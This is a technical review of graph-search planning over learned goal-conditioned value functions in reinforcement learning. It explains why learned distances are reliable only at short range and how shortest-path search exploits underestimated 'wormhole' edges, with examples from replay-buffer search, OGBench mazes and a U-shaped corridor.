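# Planning with learned value estimates that are reliable only over short distances

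## The setting: searching for a route over learned distances

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a user gives the agent a goal that changes from one episode to the next, such as a position in a building or an arrangement of blocks. A single agent has to learn to reach any such goal.

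Agents trained this way usually reach nearby goals but fail to reach distant ones. In one remedy from the late 2010s, the agent uses its learned skill for short trips, and an ordinary route-finding algorithm connects those trips into a longer route. The algorithm gets the distances it needs from the agent's own learned estimates. These tend to be good over short distances and poor over longer ones, and the poor estimates cause most of the method's problems.

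### States, actions and values

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and joint angles, or a camera image. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and gives a reward r. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onward, usually discounted so that a reward i steps in the future is multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

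Two functions summarise how well things will go. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first. Under the best possible policy, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions, and Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. To learn these values, an algorithm draws a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. It computes this sum with the current network and moves the network's Q(s, a) a little towards that target. The target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate carries over to Q(s, a).

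For goal-reaching, the network also takes the goal g as input. This makes it a goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g), which predicts the return from s when the task is to reach g.

### Hindsight relabelling

The simplest reward for reaching a goal depends only on whether the agent has arrived. An untrained agent almost never arrives, so it gets the same reward at every step and learns nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrated this with a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent must produce a given target string. A standard learner, the deep Q-network, solved the task only up to n = 13.

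The fix was to store each trajectory again under a different goal. An agent that set out for g but ended up at some other state has still demonstrated how to reach that other state. The algorithm copies the recorded transitions, replaces g with a state that the trajectory reached later, and recomputes the rewards. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. With relabelling, the same learner solved the bit-flipping task for n up to 50. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up an object), relabelling let a learner that had failed at all three solve them almost perfectly.

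*GCHR* (2025), a later paper on goal-conditioned learning, defines the candidate goals for step t of a trajectory as {φ(s_k) : t ≤ k ≤ T}, where φ extracts the part of a state that counts as the goal and T is the last step, so every candidate comes from the same trajectory as the state it is paired with. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried goals from anywhere in the agent's past experience, and these worked worst. Four or eight random states from later in the same episode worked best, and the researchers concluded that the most useful goals are those the agent is about to reach. This is sensible for training a policy but awkward for a planner, because the training pairs (s, g) then come mostly from states that happened to lie on the same trajectory.

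### From values to distances

With the right reward, a goal-conditioned value function is a distance table in disguise. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, took the device from a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and the episode then ends. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that there is no discount (γ = 1). A policy that reaches g in k steps earns a return of −k, so the best policy is the one with the fewest steps, and

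V(s, g) = −d(s, g),

where d(s, g) is the length of the shortest path from s to g. The Bellman equation gives the same answer. Substituting −d for V turns it into d(s, g) = 1 + min over a of d(s′, g), with d(g, g) = 0, which is the usual recursion for shortest paths when every step costs 1.

Most current methods do use a discount, and then the value needs a conversion. If the goal is d steps away, the optimal return is a geometric sum:

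V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

Solving for d gives

d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V).

With γ = 0.99 and V = −9.56, the bracket is 1 − 0.0956 = 0.9044, and the logarithm of 0.9044 to base 0.99 is 10, so the goal is ten steps away. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for several published agents, and the simpler d = log_γ V for agents whose reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

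An error in the value changes the converted distance much more for far goals than for near ones. At γ = 0.99 no true value can fall below −100, so the values for all large distances lie just above that number. Overestimating the value by 0.5 shortens a true distance of 10 steps to about 9.5, and one of 500 steps to about 444. A network can also output a value of −100 or less, where the logarithm is undefined, so Opryshko and colleagues clip the result to keep it finite.

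Chance in the environment distorts the estimate further. Without a discount, −V is the expected number of steps, but with one, the formula gives a lower number. If a route takes 10 steps half the time and 200 steps the other half, the average is 105, but the formula at γ = 0.99 returns about 65 because discounting understates how bad the long outcome is.

Planning over such a function helps only because the estimates and the policy get worse with distance. The planner replaces one long-range estimate, which is probably wrong, with a sum of short-range ones, which are probably about right. If V were exact, the agent could travel the shortest path without planning by taking the action with the highest Q at every step. A detour through intermediate states could never look shorter than the direct distance, because true shortest-path lengths obey the triangle inequality, d(s, w) + d(w, g) ≥ d(s,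 g).

### Search on the Replay Buffer

The method that Eysenbach and colleagues built on this idea is the template for most of the later work. The agent first learns a goal-conditioned value function and a base policy, the controller that will try to reach each intermediate point. Learning then stops and the planner takes over:

1. The planner draws a set of states from the replay buffer, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and makes each one a node of a graph. In the image-based task a node is simply a picture of what the agent once saw.
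2. For every ordered pair of nodes the network predicts a distance, which becomes the length of the edge from the first node to the second. The edges have a direction, because the way back may be longer than the way there.
3. The planner discards every edge whose predicted distance reaches a cutoff. The standard setting was 3 steps, and performance depended heavily on this number.
4. The current state and the goal join the graph temporarily, under the same rule.
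5. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the smallest total length. Starting from the current state, it repeatedly takes the unfinished node with the smallest total so far and checks whether going through that node shortens the way to any of its neighbours. Once it takes the goal node, no shorter route exists in the graph.
6. The base policy receives the first waypoint on this route as its goal and picks one action. If the goal itself is within the cutoff and no farther off than the waypoint, the policy heads straight for the goal.

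The procedure returns a single action. After taking it, the agent runs the procedure again from its new state. If the graph contains no route to the goal, the agent follows the base policy directly toward the goal.

Suppose the goal is behind a wall, nine steps away through a doorway, with four stored states along the route. The cutoff removes the direct edge from start to goal because it is too long. This leaves a chain of five edges, say 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1, so the base policy only has to travel one or two steps at a time. This assumes that the predicted distances are correct. If the network wrongly predicted that the start was two steps from a stored state on the far side of the wall, the cutoff would not remove that edge, and the graph would contain a false shortcut.

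Querying the network for all pairs of stored states at every step would be slow, so Eysenbach and colleagues did this only periodically, computed the shortest paths between all the states with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, and kept the results in a table. Each new decision then requires querying the network only for the distances from the current state to the stored states and from the stored states to the goal. The success rate showed no discernible drop when the graph had 100 stored states instead of 1,000.

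Without a discount, the true value of an unreachable goal is minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. The planner's network instead predicts a probability for each possible distance, with a last bin for "this far or farther". The Bellman update then simply moves the predicted probabilities one bin further out to account for the extra step. A version of the planner without these bins did worse than choosing actions at random.

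### The image-navigation test of 2019

The main experiment took place in simulated 3D houses. The agent saw a small panorama stitched from four colour or depth images. It had no map and moved north, south, east or west. During training, 80% of the episodes had a goal within 4 steps of the start. Eysenbach and colleagues had tuned this proportion to make the policy without search as good as possible. They tested goals from 2 to 20 steps away, with 30 random start-goal pairs at each distance, and repeated everything with 5 random seeds. An attempt succeeded if the agent came within a metre of the goal in at most 100 steps.

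With search, the agent reached about 90% of the goals across the range of distances. Its base policy was a C51 agent, which learns distributions of returns. Without search, the success rate of the same kind of agent fell quickly as the distance grew, as did the success rates of three other methods. The closest competitor was semi-parametric topological memory, an earlier graph-search method that learns distances differently. Eysenbach and colleagues tried that method's policy in their own planner and success did not change, so the policy does not explain the gap between the two methods.

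A second experiment trained the agent in 100 houses and tested it in 22 new ones, where it first collected 1,000 random observations to use as nodes. With search, it reached almost 80% of the goals 10 steps away and 40% of those 20 steps away. Without search, it reached under 20% of the nearer goals and close to none of the farther ones.

These results are strong for 2019, but the problem is small. Most runs in the main test used one hand-picked house (a second house gave nearly identical results), the agent had four actions, and the farthest goal was 20 steps away. The paper is also inconsistent about its training method. One appendix describes hindsight relabelling as part of the image experiments, while another lists it among the failed experiments because it hurt the policy without search and made no difference to the policy with search.

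### The OGBench mazes

Newer work mostly uses offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories instead of exploring for itself. The planner then draws its nodes from that dataset. The usual test is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulated tasks for offline goal-conditioned learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all its experiments on versions of OGBench tasks with a single fixed goal.

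The mazes are the part that matters for planning. The agent steers a point (PointMaze), a four-legged robot with 8 joints (AntMaze) or a humanoid with 21 joints (HumanoidMaze) through medium, large and giant layouts. The longest route takes the humanoid about 3,000 steps, compared with 20 steps in the 2019 test. Each maze has five fixed start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate over them.

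Each maze also comes with several datasets. In the "navigate" dataset, a noisy expert heads for one random goal after another, so a single trajectory can cover a long route. In the "stitch" dataset, no trajectory is longer than 4 maze cells. To solve the test tasks, the agent has to join up to 8 of them into a route that no single trajectory followed, which is called stitching. The "explore" dataset records random wandering.

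Park and colleagues report success rates for three learning methods without a planner, and these rates differ greatly between the first two datasets. GCIQL learns its values with a regression that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. QRL builds the triangle inequality into its network. HIQL learns one value function and derives two policies from it, one that proposes subgoals and one that tries to reach them.

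| Maze | GCIQL, navigate | GCIQL, stitch | QRL, navigate | QRL, stitch | HIQL, navigate | HIQL, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze giant | 0% | 0% | 68% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| AntMaze medium | 71% | 29% | 88% | 59% | 96% | 94% |
| AntMaze large | 34% | 7% | 75% | 18% | 91% | 67% |
| AntMaze giant | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| HumanoidMaze giant | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

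Changing the dataset barely affects HIQL's performance in the medium AntMaze but sharply reduces it in the giant one. The maze and the robot are the same in both columns, so the drop comes from the lack of long recorded routes.

Graph search also helps here. Opryshko and colleagues added it to trained agents without changing the agents themselves. They ran Dijkstra's algorithm over 4,000 states from the dataset, with a steep penalty on long edges instead of a strict cutoff. In the giant HumanoidMaze with stitch data, HIQL's success rate rose from 4.4% in their own runs to 78.1%. In the giant AntMaze, they also tested the agents without a planner on goals n steps along an expert's route, allowing 1.5n steps to get there. Success rates fell as n grew, much as they had in the 2019 experiments in houses.

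### Every pair of nodes

A graph of 1,000 nodes has almost a million ordered pairs of nodes, and one of 4,000 nodes has about 16 million. The planner needs a predicted distance for each pair before it can decide which edges to keep.

Training covers these pairs very unevenly. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories of equal length, two states drawn at random come from the same trajectory about once in a thousand draws, and in half of those cases the trajectory visited them in the wrong order. In OGBench's stitch data, no trajectory links two places more than four cells apart. The network can fill some of the gaps because trajectories cross and nearby states look alike. Several of the methods that Park and colleagues tested also train on goals drawn at random from the whole dataset, but the recorded trajectory seldom shows the distance to a random goal. The reward is −1, as it is for nearly every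 other pair, and the rest of the training target is the network's own estimate at the next state.

So for most pairs of nodes, the predicted distance is an extrapolation. The cutoff can't identify these pairs because it depends only on the prediction. It removes a distant pair if the network predicts a long distance, but keeps the pair if the network wrongly predicts a short one.

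## Why value estimates fail for pairs not covered in training

The accuracy of a learned distance depends on the pair (s, g), and in particular on how many steps separate s from g along routes in the data. Even if an agent has visited s and g hundreds of times each, V(s, g) can be badly wrong if training never paired them, because the pair is still out-of-distribution. The estimate between two neighbouring states can be excellent even when the agent is far from both.

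Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe stitching in the same terms. The algorithm trains on some (state, goal) pairs and then has to handle pairs whose state and goal never occurred together in the data. They argue that there is no reason to expect plain supervised learning methods to do this, however large the dataset and the network.

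*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect in a world of two rooms connected by a door. The agent is a dot that sees the rooms from above and has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room. In the ordinary dataset of 3 million transitions, about 35% of the trajectories pass through the door. In a second dataset, every trajectory stays in one room. The second dataset covers both rooms, so the agent meets few new states at test time, but no trajectory contains a pair of states in different rooms. With this dataset, GCIQL's success rate fell from 93.6% to 22.0%, and HIQL's from 96.4% to 26.3%.

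These figures measure whole agents, not just their value estimates. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded actions and learns no values, fell about as far, from 86.0% to 8.4%. HILP, which maps states to points so that the straight-line distance between two points matches the number of steps between the states, stayed at 100%. No trajectory in the data led through the door, so HILP must have extrapolated, correctly in this case. Estimates for out-of-distribution pairs can therefore be right, but the data no longer guarantee it.

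### More pairs than any dataset can cover

Huang, Liu and Su (2019), in *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching*, describe the coverage problem by counting states and pairs of states. If an m-dimensional state space contains a ball of radius R, the number of states grows as R^m and the number of pairs as R^(2m). On a flat floor, where m = 2, doubling the radius gives 4 times as many states and 16 times as many pairs.

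The number of recorded pairs grows much more slowly than the number of possible pairs. In a dataset of a million states, relabeling each state with goals up to 200 steps later on the same trajectory covers at most 200 million of the trillion possible pairs, or 0.02%. Doubling the number of trajectories doubles the number of recorded pairs but quadruples the number of possible pairs, so the covered share halves.

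This count overstates the problem a little, because the network does not need to see every pair. Neighbouring states have similar distances to most goals, and in a maze of fixed size new trajectories mostly run close to old ones. But two states recorded in the same trajectory can never be farther apart than its length, however many trajectories are collected. In the two-room world, where the hardest test route takes about 90 steps, Sobal and colleagues cut the trajectories from 91 steps to 16 and kept the total at 3 million transitions. The goal-conditioned methods failed when trained on the short trajectories.

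Huang and colleagues found that an agent trained with hindsight relabelling kept a stable success rate on easy goals but seldom reached the hardest ones consistently, and concluded that its values were reliable locally. They then restricted relabelling further, to goals within a fixed number of steps, and used a graph for longer distances. This improves the estimates for the short edges a planner will use, but gives the network even less evidence about long distances, which the planner still has to identify as long.

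Each state can instead be paired with goals from the whole dataset, but this did not help when Sobal and colleagues tried it with the short trajectories. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that mixing in unrelated states as goals lowered performance for every algorithm tested. Policies trained by imitation on ever more distant goals also got worse at reaching nearby ones, although a sampling scheme that still favoured close goals could keep performance high. Both results concern policies, but random goals are more useful for training a value function, because they provide its only training on pairs that no trajectory connects. How good that training is depends on where the targets come from.

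### Copying estimates that nothing has corrected

When the goal comes from a different trajectory, most of the training target is the network's own estimate. Training on these estimates, called bootstrapping, works if accurate values spread backwards from the goal through a chain of transitions that the training data covers well. If an update depends on an input without training data, it copies whatever the network outputs for that input.

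In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values a network assigns to state-action pairs missing from the data. Updates then spread these values to other estimates. When the network also takes a goal as input, a state-action pair that appears in the data can still be new in combination with a particular goal, because the data don't show how the action affects reaching that goal.

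They also proved that in the simplest case, where the values are stored in a table instead of computed by a network, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values of a different environment. In that environment, any untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial table entry. This is a bad default for distances. With a reward of −1 per step and a table that starts at zero, every untried action has a value of zero, which is the value of having already arrived. In a neural network, training on other inputs shifts the initial values of untried actions, but nothing in the data pulls them towards the correct ones.

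The maximum in the Bellman equation makes this worse. Suppose the goal is 40 steps away from s′ whichever of four actions the agent takes. The network has no data there, and it estimates the four distances as 44, 38, 41 and 37 steps. These estimates are correct on average, but the update uses only the shortest, 37. The state before s′ therefore gets a target of 38 steps, although its true distance is 41.

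Taking the maximum of several value estimates tends to give too high a value, even if the errors average zero, because it favours actions whose estimates are too high. This is called maximisation bias. If the errors of four equally good actions follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest error is about 1.03σ on average. The next update can add more bias. With independent errors with a standard deviation of half a step at every state, a route of 20 steps would appear to be about 10 steps long. The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the others, because the maximum usually selects that action anyway. When the goal is distant, though, the actions are nearly tied, because a wrong move adds only a step or two to the route.

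Fujimoto and colleagues measured the damage on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an agent with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and let a second DDPG agent learn only from recorded data. There were three versions:

- The second agent received everything the first had experienced in a million steps, with strong random noise in the actions to make the data varied.
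- Both agents learned at the same time from the same growing store of data.
- A fully trained expert recorded a million transitions.

In all three versions, the second agent did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second version is the most informative because the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset and differed mainly in which one chose the actions. With the expert's data, the second agent soon began taking actions that the expert never took, because the network assigned them high values. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that on several Atari games, the existing algorithms for fixed datasets also did worse than the policy that had recorded the data.

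An agent that explores can correct an overestimated value by trying the action, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. An agent that learns offline can't try the action. Even an exploring agent tests only the pairs it attempts, and in the 2019 house experiments most of those pairs were close together.

Newer offline methods avoid part of the problem. HIQL trains its values only on recorded next states and never evaluates an untried action. The training data can still lack information about the pair (s′, g). Park, Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge in *HIQL* (2023) that the method is biased because it ignores actions, so it cannot distinguish good outcomes caused by the action from those caused by chance. In a stochastic environment it tends to overestimate values, which makes the estimated distances too short.

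### States that appear only as targets

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a source of uncorrected targets besides missing actions. It affects methods that first learn a model of how the environment responds, then train on imagined trajectories of k steps that the model generates from recorded states. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, these methods failed completely on most of the tasks, although researchers had attributed the remaining failures to errors in the model.

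One explanation involves edge-of-reach states, which the agent can reach in k steps, the length of an imagined trajectory, but no sooner under any policy. Such a state occurs only at the end of a trajectory, so it appears in the data as the next state s′ and never as the current state s. Its value is used in the targets for other states but is never updated itself. If that value starts too high, it stays too high, and the error spreads to the estimates for other states.

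The results support this explanation over model error. To produce the learned values, model error would have had to inflate rewards to about 10⁸, but the rewards in the imagined trajectories stayed below 10. In a small two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, cutting trajectories from 30 steps to 10 made the values explode, and correcting the values only at the edge-of-reach states stopped this.

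In a fixed dataset of short trajectories, the last state of each trajectory appears as a next state s′ but has no recorded successor. When the goal lies on a different trajectory, the value estimates along the whole trajectory therefore depend partly on the network's output at that last state. Another trajectory may pass close by and provide training data there. If none does, the data doesn't constrain that output. Shorter trajectories produce more of these endpoints for the same number of transitions.

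### Similar inputs on two sides of a wall

For pairs not covered in training, networks tend to give outputs similar to those they learned for similar inputs. They need this tendency to fill gaps in the data, but in a maze it often gives the wrong answer. Two positions on either side of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, but one may be 2 steps from the goal and the other 45. If V = γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ = 0.99, their values should be 0.98 and 0.64. The network has to learn a sharp change in value exactly at the wall, and it will do so only if the data require it. If the data pair this goal with the nearer position but not the farther one, the network will tend to predict that both are close to the goal. In tasks with image inputs, it can similarly treat two distant corridors that look alike as if they were close together.

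*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) maps learned values for the large AntMaze with stitch data. With an ordinary network, GCIVL, a relative of GCIQL that learns V(s, g) without actions, gave high values to states close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood between them. The maps for QRL, whose network always satisfies the triangle inequality, followed the corridors.

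The two methods differ in both their networks and their training objectives, so Kang and colleagues swapped the networks. GCIVL leaked less with QRL's network, which is reasonable evidence that the architecture matters, at least for the mazes. This result also suggests one of the remedies in "Training a value function with fewer false shortcuts". QRL failed to learn usable values with an ordinary network, so that test provides little evidence about leaking.

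GCIVL's average success rate fell from 48% in the medium mazes to 16% in the large ones and 0% in the giant ones. Leaking may not be the only cause, since the larger mazes also have longer routes. But leaking is the most dangerous of these errors for a planner, because it makes the predicted distance short between states that are close on the map but far apart by any route through the maze, and a distance cutoff keeps those edges.

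### Small differences between distant states

At long range, a value function can be nearly right and still useless for choosing a direction. In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a line that moves one unit left or right per step, with the goal T units to its right. With no discount, the true value is −(T − 1) after a step to the right and −(T + 1) after a step to the left. The difference is 2, however far away the goal is.

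Now assume that the error of each estimate is random, independent of the others, and proportional to the value, with standard deviation σ times the true distance. The errors of the two estimates then have variances σ²(T − 1)² and σ²(T + 1)², which add up to 2σ²(T² + 1). The agent goes the wrong way when the difference in errors exceeds 2, and the probability of this is

Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, an error of 10% of the distance, the agent errs 0.3% of the time at T = 5, 8% at T = 10 and 39% at T = 50. At T = 100 it errs 44% of the time, close to a coin toss.

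Splitting the trip makes errors less likely. If one policy picks a subgoal k steps away and another heads for it, the probability of error is at most the sum of two terms like the one above, with T/k and k in place of T. For T = 100 and k = 10, this bound is 16%, compared with 44% without the split. Park and colleagues use this to justify a hierarchy of two policies, but the argument applies equally to a planner's waypoints.

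Assuming independent errors overstates the problem. Networks are smooth, so the errors at two neighbouring states are usually similar and largely cancel when the states' values are compared. Measurements on trained networks are more convincing than the toy case. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, recorded near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps in four long tasks and evaluated HIQL's value function along them. Close to the goal, the values matched the optimal ones. Beyond a certain distance from it, a state farther along the route often had a lower value than an earlier one.

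The same researchers tested whether HIQL's lower policy caused its failures. On eight difficult mazes, HIQL often succeeded less than 20% of the time. When they kept the lower policy but replaced the learned subgoals with the centre of the next maze cell on the true shortest path, the success rate rose to around 90%. The agent could therefore travel short distances reliably when it was given the route.

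Discounting shrinks the signal further. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, true values range from −100 to 0. Moving one step closer to the goal raises the true value by 0.91 from 10 steps away, by 0.05 from 300 steps away, and by about 0.00004 from 1,000 steps away, which is too small for a network's estimates to capture.

*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by taking pairs of states from OGBench trajectories and computing the rank correlation between the difference in learned value and the true progress towards the goal. In PointMaze, the correlation for an ordinary value function fell to about zero well before the longest distances. A version whose update treated 8 steps as one still had a correlation of about 0.5 at twice the distance where the ordinary function's reached zero,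 but it ranked nearby states less well because it blurs differences of a few steps. The best number of steps to treat as one grew with the distance to the goal in every maze tested, up to 3 in AntMaze and 13 in HumanoidMaze, so any fixed number is a compromise.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers and Ji, 2025) proves that, under some assumptions, a policy trained on nearby goals can still succeed at arbitrarily distant ones. To do so, the policy must pick the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way to it. The disordered values that Ahn and colleagues measured show that at least one widely used method does not achieve this through ordinary training.

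### From value errors to distance errors

Converting values to distances magnifies value errors at long range. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, then V = γ^d at d steps from the goal, and one more step changes the value by roughly (1 − γ)γ^d. A small value error ε therefore shifts the distance estimate by about ε / ((1 − γ)γ^d) steps. For a fixed ε, this shift grows in proportion to 1/γ^d, which is also the factor by which discounting shrinks the value.

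With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.02 has these effects:

| True distance | True value | Distance if the value is 0.02 too high | Distance if the value is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.970 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 94.7 | 105.6 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 266 | 352 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 389 | undefined |

The error shortens a 10-step distance by about 2 steps and a 300-step distance by about 34. Beyond that, different distances produce increasingly similar estimates. With the same error, a goal 1,000 steps away and a goal the agent can never reach, which has a true value of 0, both appear to be 389 steps away.

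A discount factor closer to 1 makes distant goals easier to tell apart by value, but makes estimates of short distances less precise. With γ = 0.999, an error of +0.02 shortens the estimated distance to a goal 300 steps away by only 27 steps. But the true value at 10 steps is 0.990, so the same error pushes the estimate above 1, which doesn't correspond to any distance. If the planner clips the value to 1, the goal appears to be zero steps away.

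Converting values to distances rarely creates a false shortcut by itself when the cutoff is tight. At γ = 0.99, a 300-step pair looks like a 3-step pair only if its value is too high by 0.92, almost the whole range. An error that large has to come from extrapolation, such as a high value for two states that are close in space but separated by a wall. The errors that conversion magnifies matter more for planners that keep long edges, because a modest value error can take tens of steps off a long edge and change which route looks shortest.

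### Layouts that training did not include

All the cases so far involve one fixed environment. In a new environment, every pair is out-of-distribution to some degree. A milder form of this problem occurs when the environment is familiar but the goals are in a new region. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks, pushing an object and picking it up. Training used goals from only one quadrant of the workspace, and the test used goals from all of it. A network with built-in rotational symmetry did better than an ordinary one and varied less between its three runs. The designers knew in advance how the unseen region resembled the seen one, but such knowledge isn't available for the walls in an unfamiliar maze.

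Sobal and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes with walls placed at random on a 4 × 4 grid, using a million transitions in each case, and then tested them on new layouts. The agent's input included a view of the maze from above that showed the walls. In a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded 97–100% of the time. On new layouts, the five methods that do not learn a model of the environment generalised poorly, and they got worse as the layouts differed more from those in training. The sixth method, which learns to predict the next state and searches over sequences of actions, still performed well with only 5 training layouts.

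The study also plots the distances behind one of these failures. HILP, which had handled the missing door perfectly, produced distances that rose smoothly and mostly correctly across the mazes it had trained on but were mostly noise in new mazes. These plots are the study's most direct evidence that the estimates themselves fail, although they cover only a few mazes and don't give an error rate.

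The 2019 planner of Eysenbach and colleagues is an apparent exception, because it reached most goals 10 steps away in houses it had never trained on. But the agent had trained in more environments, and it first collected observations in each new house to use as nodes. More importantly, the planner used the network's estimates only for short distances. These estimates carry over between houses because whether two views are a step or two apart depends mostly on what is visible in them, while the distance across a whole maze depends on every wall along the way. Without search, the same agent missed most of these goals, which fits the later result.

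The short estimates did not transfer perfectly either. The planner succeeded on almost 80% of 10-step trips but only 40% of 20-step trips. If a 20-step trip were just two independent 10-step trips, the success rate would have been about 64%. The experiment does not show whether the base policy or the distances caused the extra failures. One possible reason is that a longer search gives the planner more chances to pick a wrong edge.

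## How a shortest-path search selects the wrong estimates

A shortest-path search compares a huge number of routes and returns the one with the smallest total estimated distance, so it is more likely to use an edge whose length the network underestimates than one it predicts correctly. Even if the network predicts nearly every distance correctly, a few underestimates can therefore lead the agent into a wall.

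### One false edge in a U-shaped corridor

In this example, a corridor bends into a U, with a thin wall between its two parallel arms. The start is at the tip of one arm and the goal is at the tip of the other, just across the wall. The only real route follows the corridor around the bend and takes 40 steps. The planner has a stored state every 2 steps along this route. The start is labelled w0, the stored states w1 to w19, and the goal w20. Edges of 2 steps connect neighbouring states in both directions, so the real route consists of 20 edges. The cutoff is 3 steps.

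States w1 and w19 face each other across the wall, 36 steps apart by the corridor. The network predicts 2 steps from w1 to w19 because the two positions are so close in space. All its other predictions are correct. The cutoff keeps the false edge, and Dijkstra's algorithm then does the following:

1. From w0 it reaches w1, with a total of 2.
2. From w1 it reaches w2 by the real edge and w19 by the false one, each with a total of 4.
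3. From w19 it reaches the goal, with a total of 6. No unfinished node has a smaller total, so it takes the goal and stops.

The search returns the route w0, w1, w19, w20, with a predicted length of 6 steps. It has explored the real route only as far as w3. Eysenbach and colleagues called an edge like the one from w1 to w19 a wormhole, because the plan would work only if the agent could teleport.

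The agent walks to w1, receives w19 as its next waypoint and pushes against the wall. The 36-step route around the wall is too long for the base policy. Point-U, one of Eysenbach and colleagues' test worlds, is a small U-shaped environment where a move into a wall leaves the agent at the nearest free point. In such a world, the agent can push forever without moving any closer to the waypoint.

Planning again from w1 doesn't help, because the predicted distances depend only on the two states and the network's weights, and neither has changed. The search finds the same false edge, now with a predicted total of 4 steps against 38 for the real route.

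Suppose random noise in the agent's movements carries it a little way down the corridor. From state w_k, the predicted length of the route back through the false edge is 2k + 2 steps, and the length of the real route is 40 − 2k. The false route looks shorter from every state up to w9, where its predicted length is 20 steps and the real route's length is 22. The agent would have to drift 20 steps from the start, to w10, before the planner chose the real route.

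Replanning can produce a different route only if the agent's state, the nodes or the estimates change. A planner can change the estimates by recording the failed attempt and removing the edge (see "Planning with uncertain edges and repairing the graph"). Opryshko and colleagues found that frequent replanning typically brought little benefit in the OGBench mazes, but they attribute this to the first routes already being good.

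### Too short is worse than too long

Now suppose the network makes the opposite mistake and predicts 12 steps for the edge from w5 to w6, which really takes 2. If a detour through a spare state nearby adds one step, the search takes the detour. The agent then takes one extra step, and would still take only one extra if the prediction were 12,000. Overestimating an edge lengthens the agent's path by at most the extra length of the best route that avoids that edge.

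A shortest-path search uses an underestimated edge in every route that the edge appears to shorten, including routes that would otherwise have stayed far away from it. In the corridor, a single wrong prediction ruins the plan from 10 of the 20 starting states.

Overestimates are harmless only if the graph has a route around them. The bare corridor has no spare state, so the cutoff would remove the edge from w5 to w6 and leave no real route. Opryshko and colleagues found that, with a strict cutoff, noisy estimates often broke up the graph in this way on stitching tasks. Adding a large safety margin to every distance therefore can't protect a planner.

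Estimates that are too low can make the search choose the wrong path here because they are used as edge lengths, which determine the answer. Low estimates are safe in A*, a search algorithm that uses a rough guess of the remaining distance to decide where to look first, because the guess affects only the order of the search and the edge lengths are exact.

Robot builders sometimes design for this asymmetry. *WildOS* (2026), a system for finding objects outdoors, has to estimate the distance from the edge of the explored area to a goal beyond it. The straight-line distance can be too short if the line crosses occupied or already explored ground. The planner instead finds the shortest collision-free path on a coarse grid, which requires a map but is meant to avoid ever underestimating the distance to the goal.

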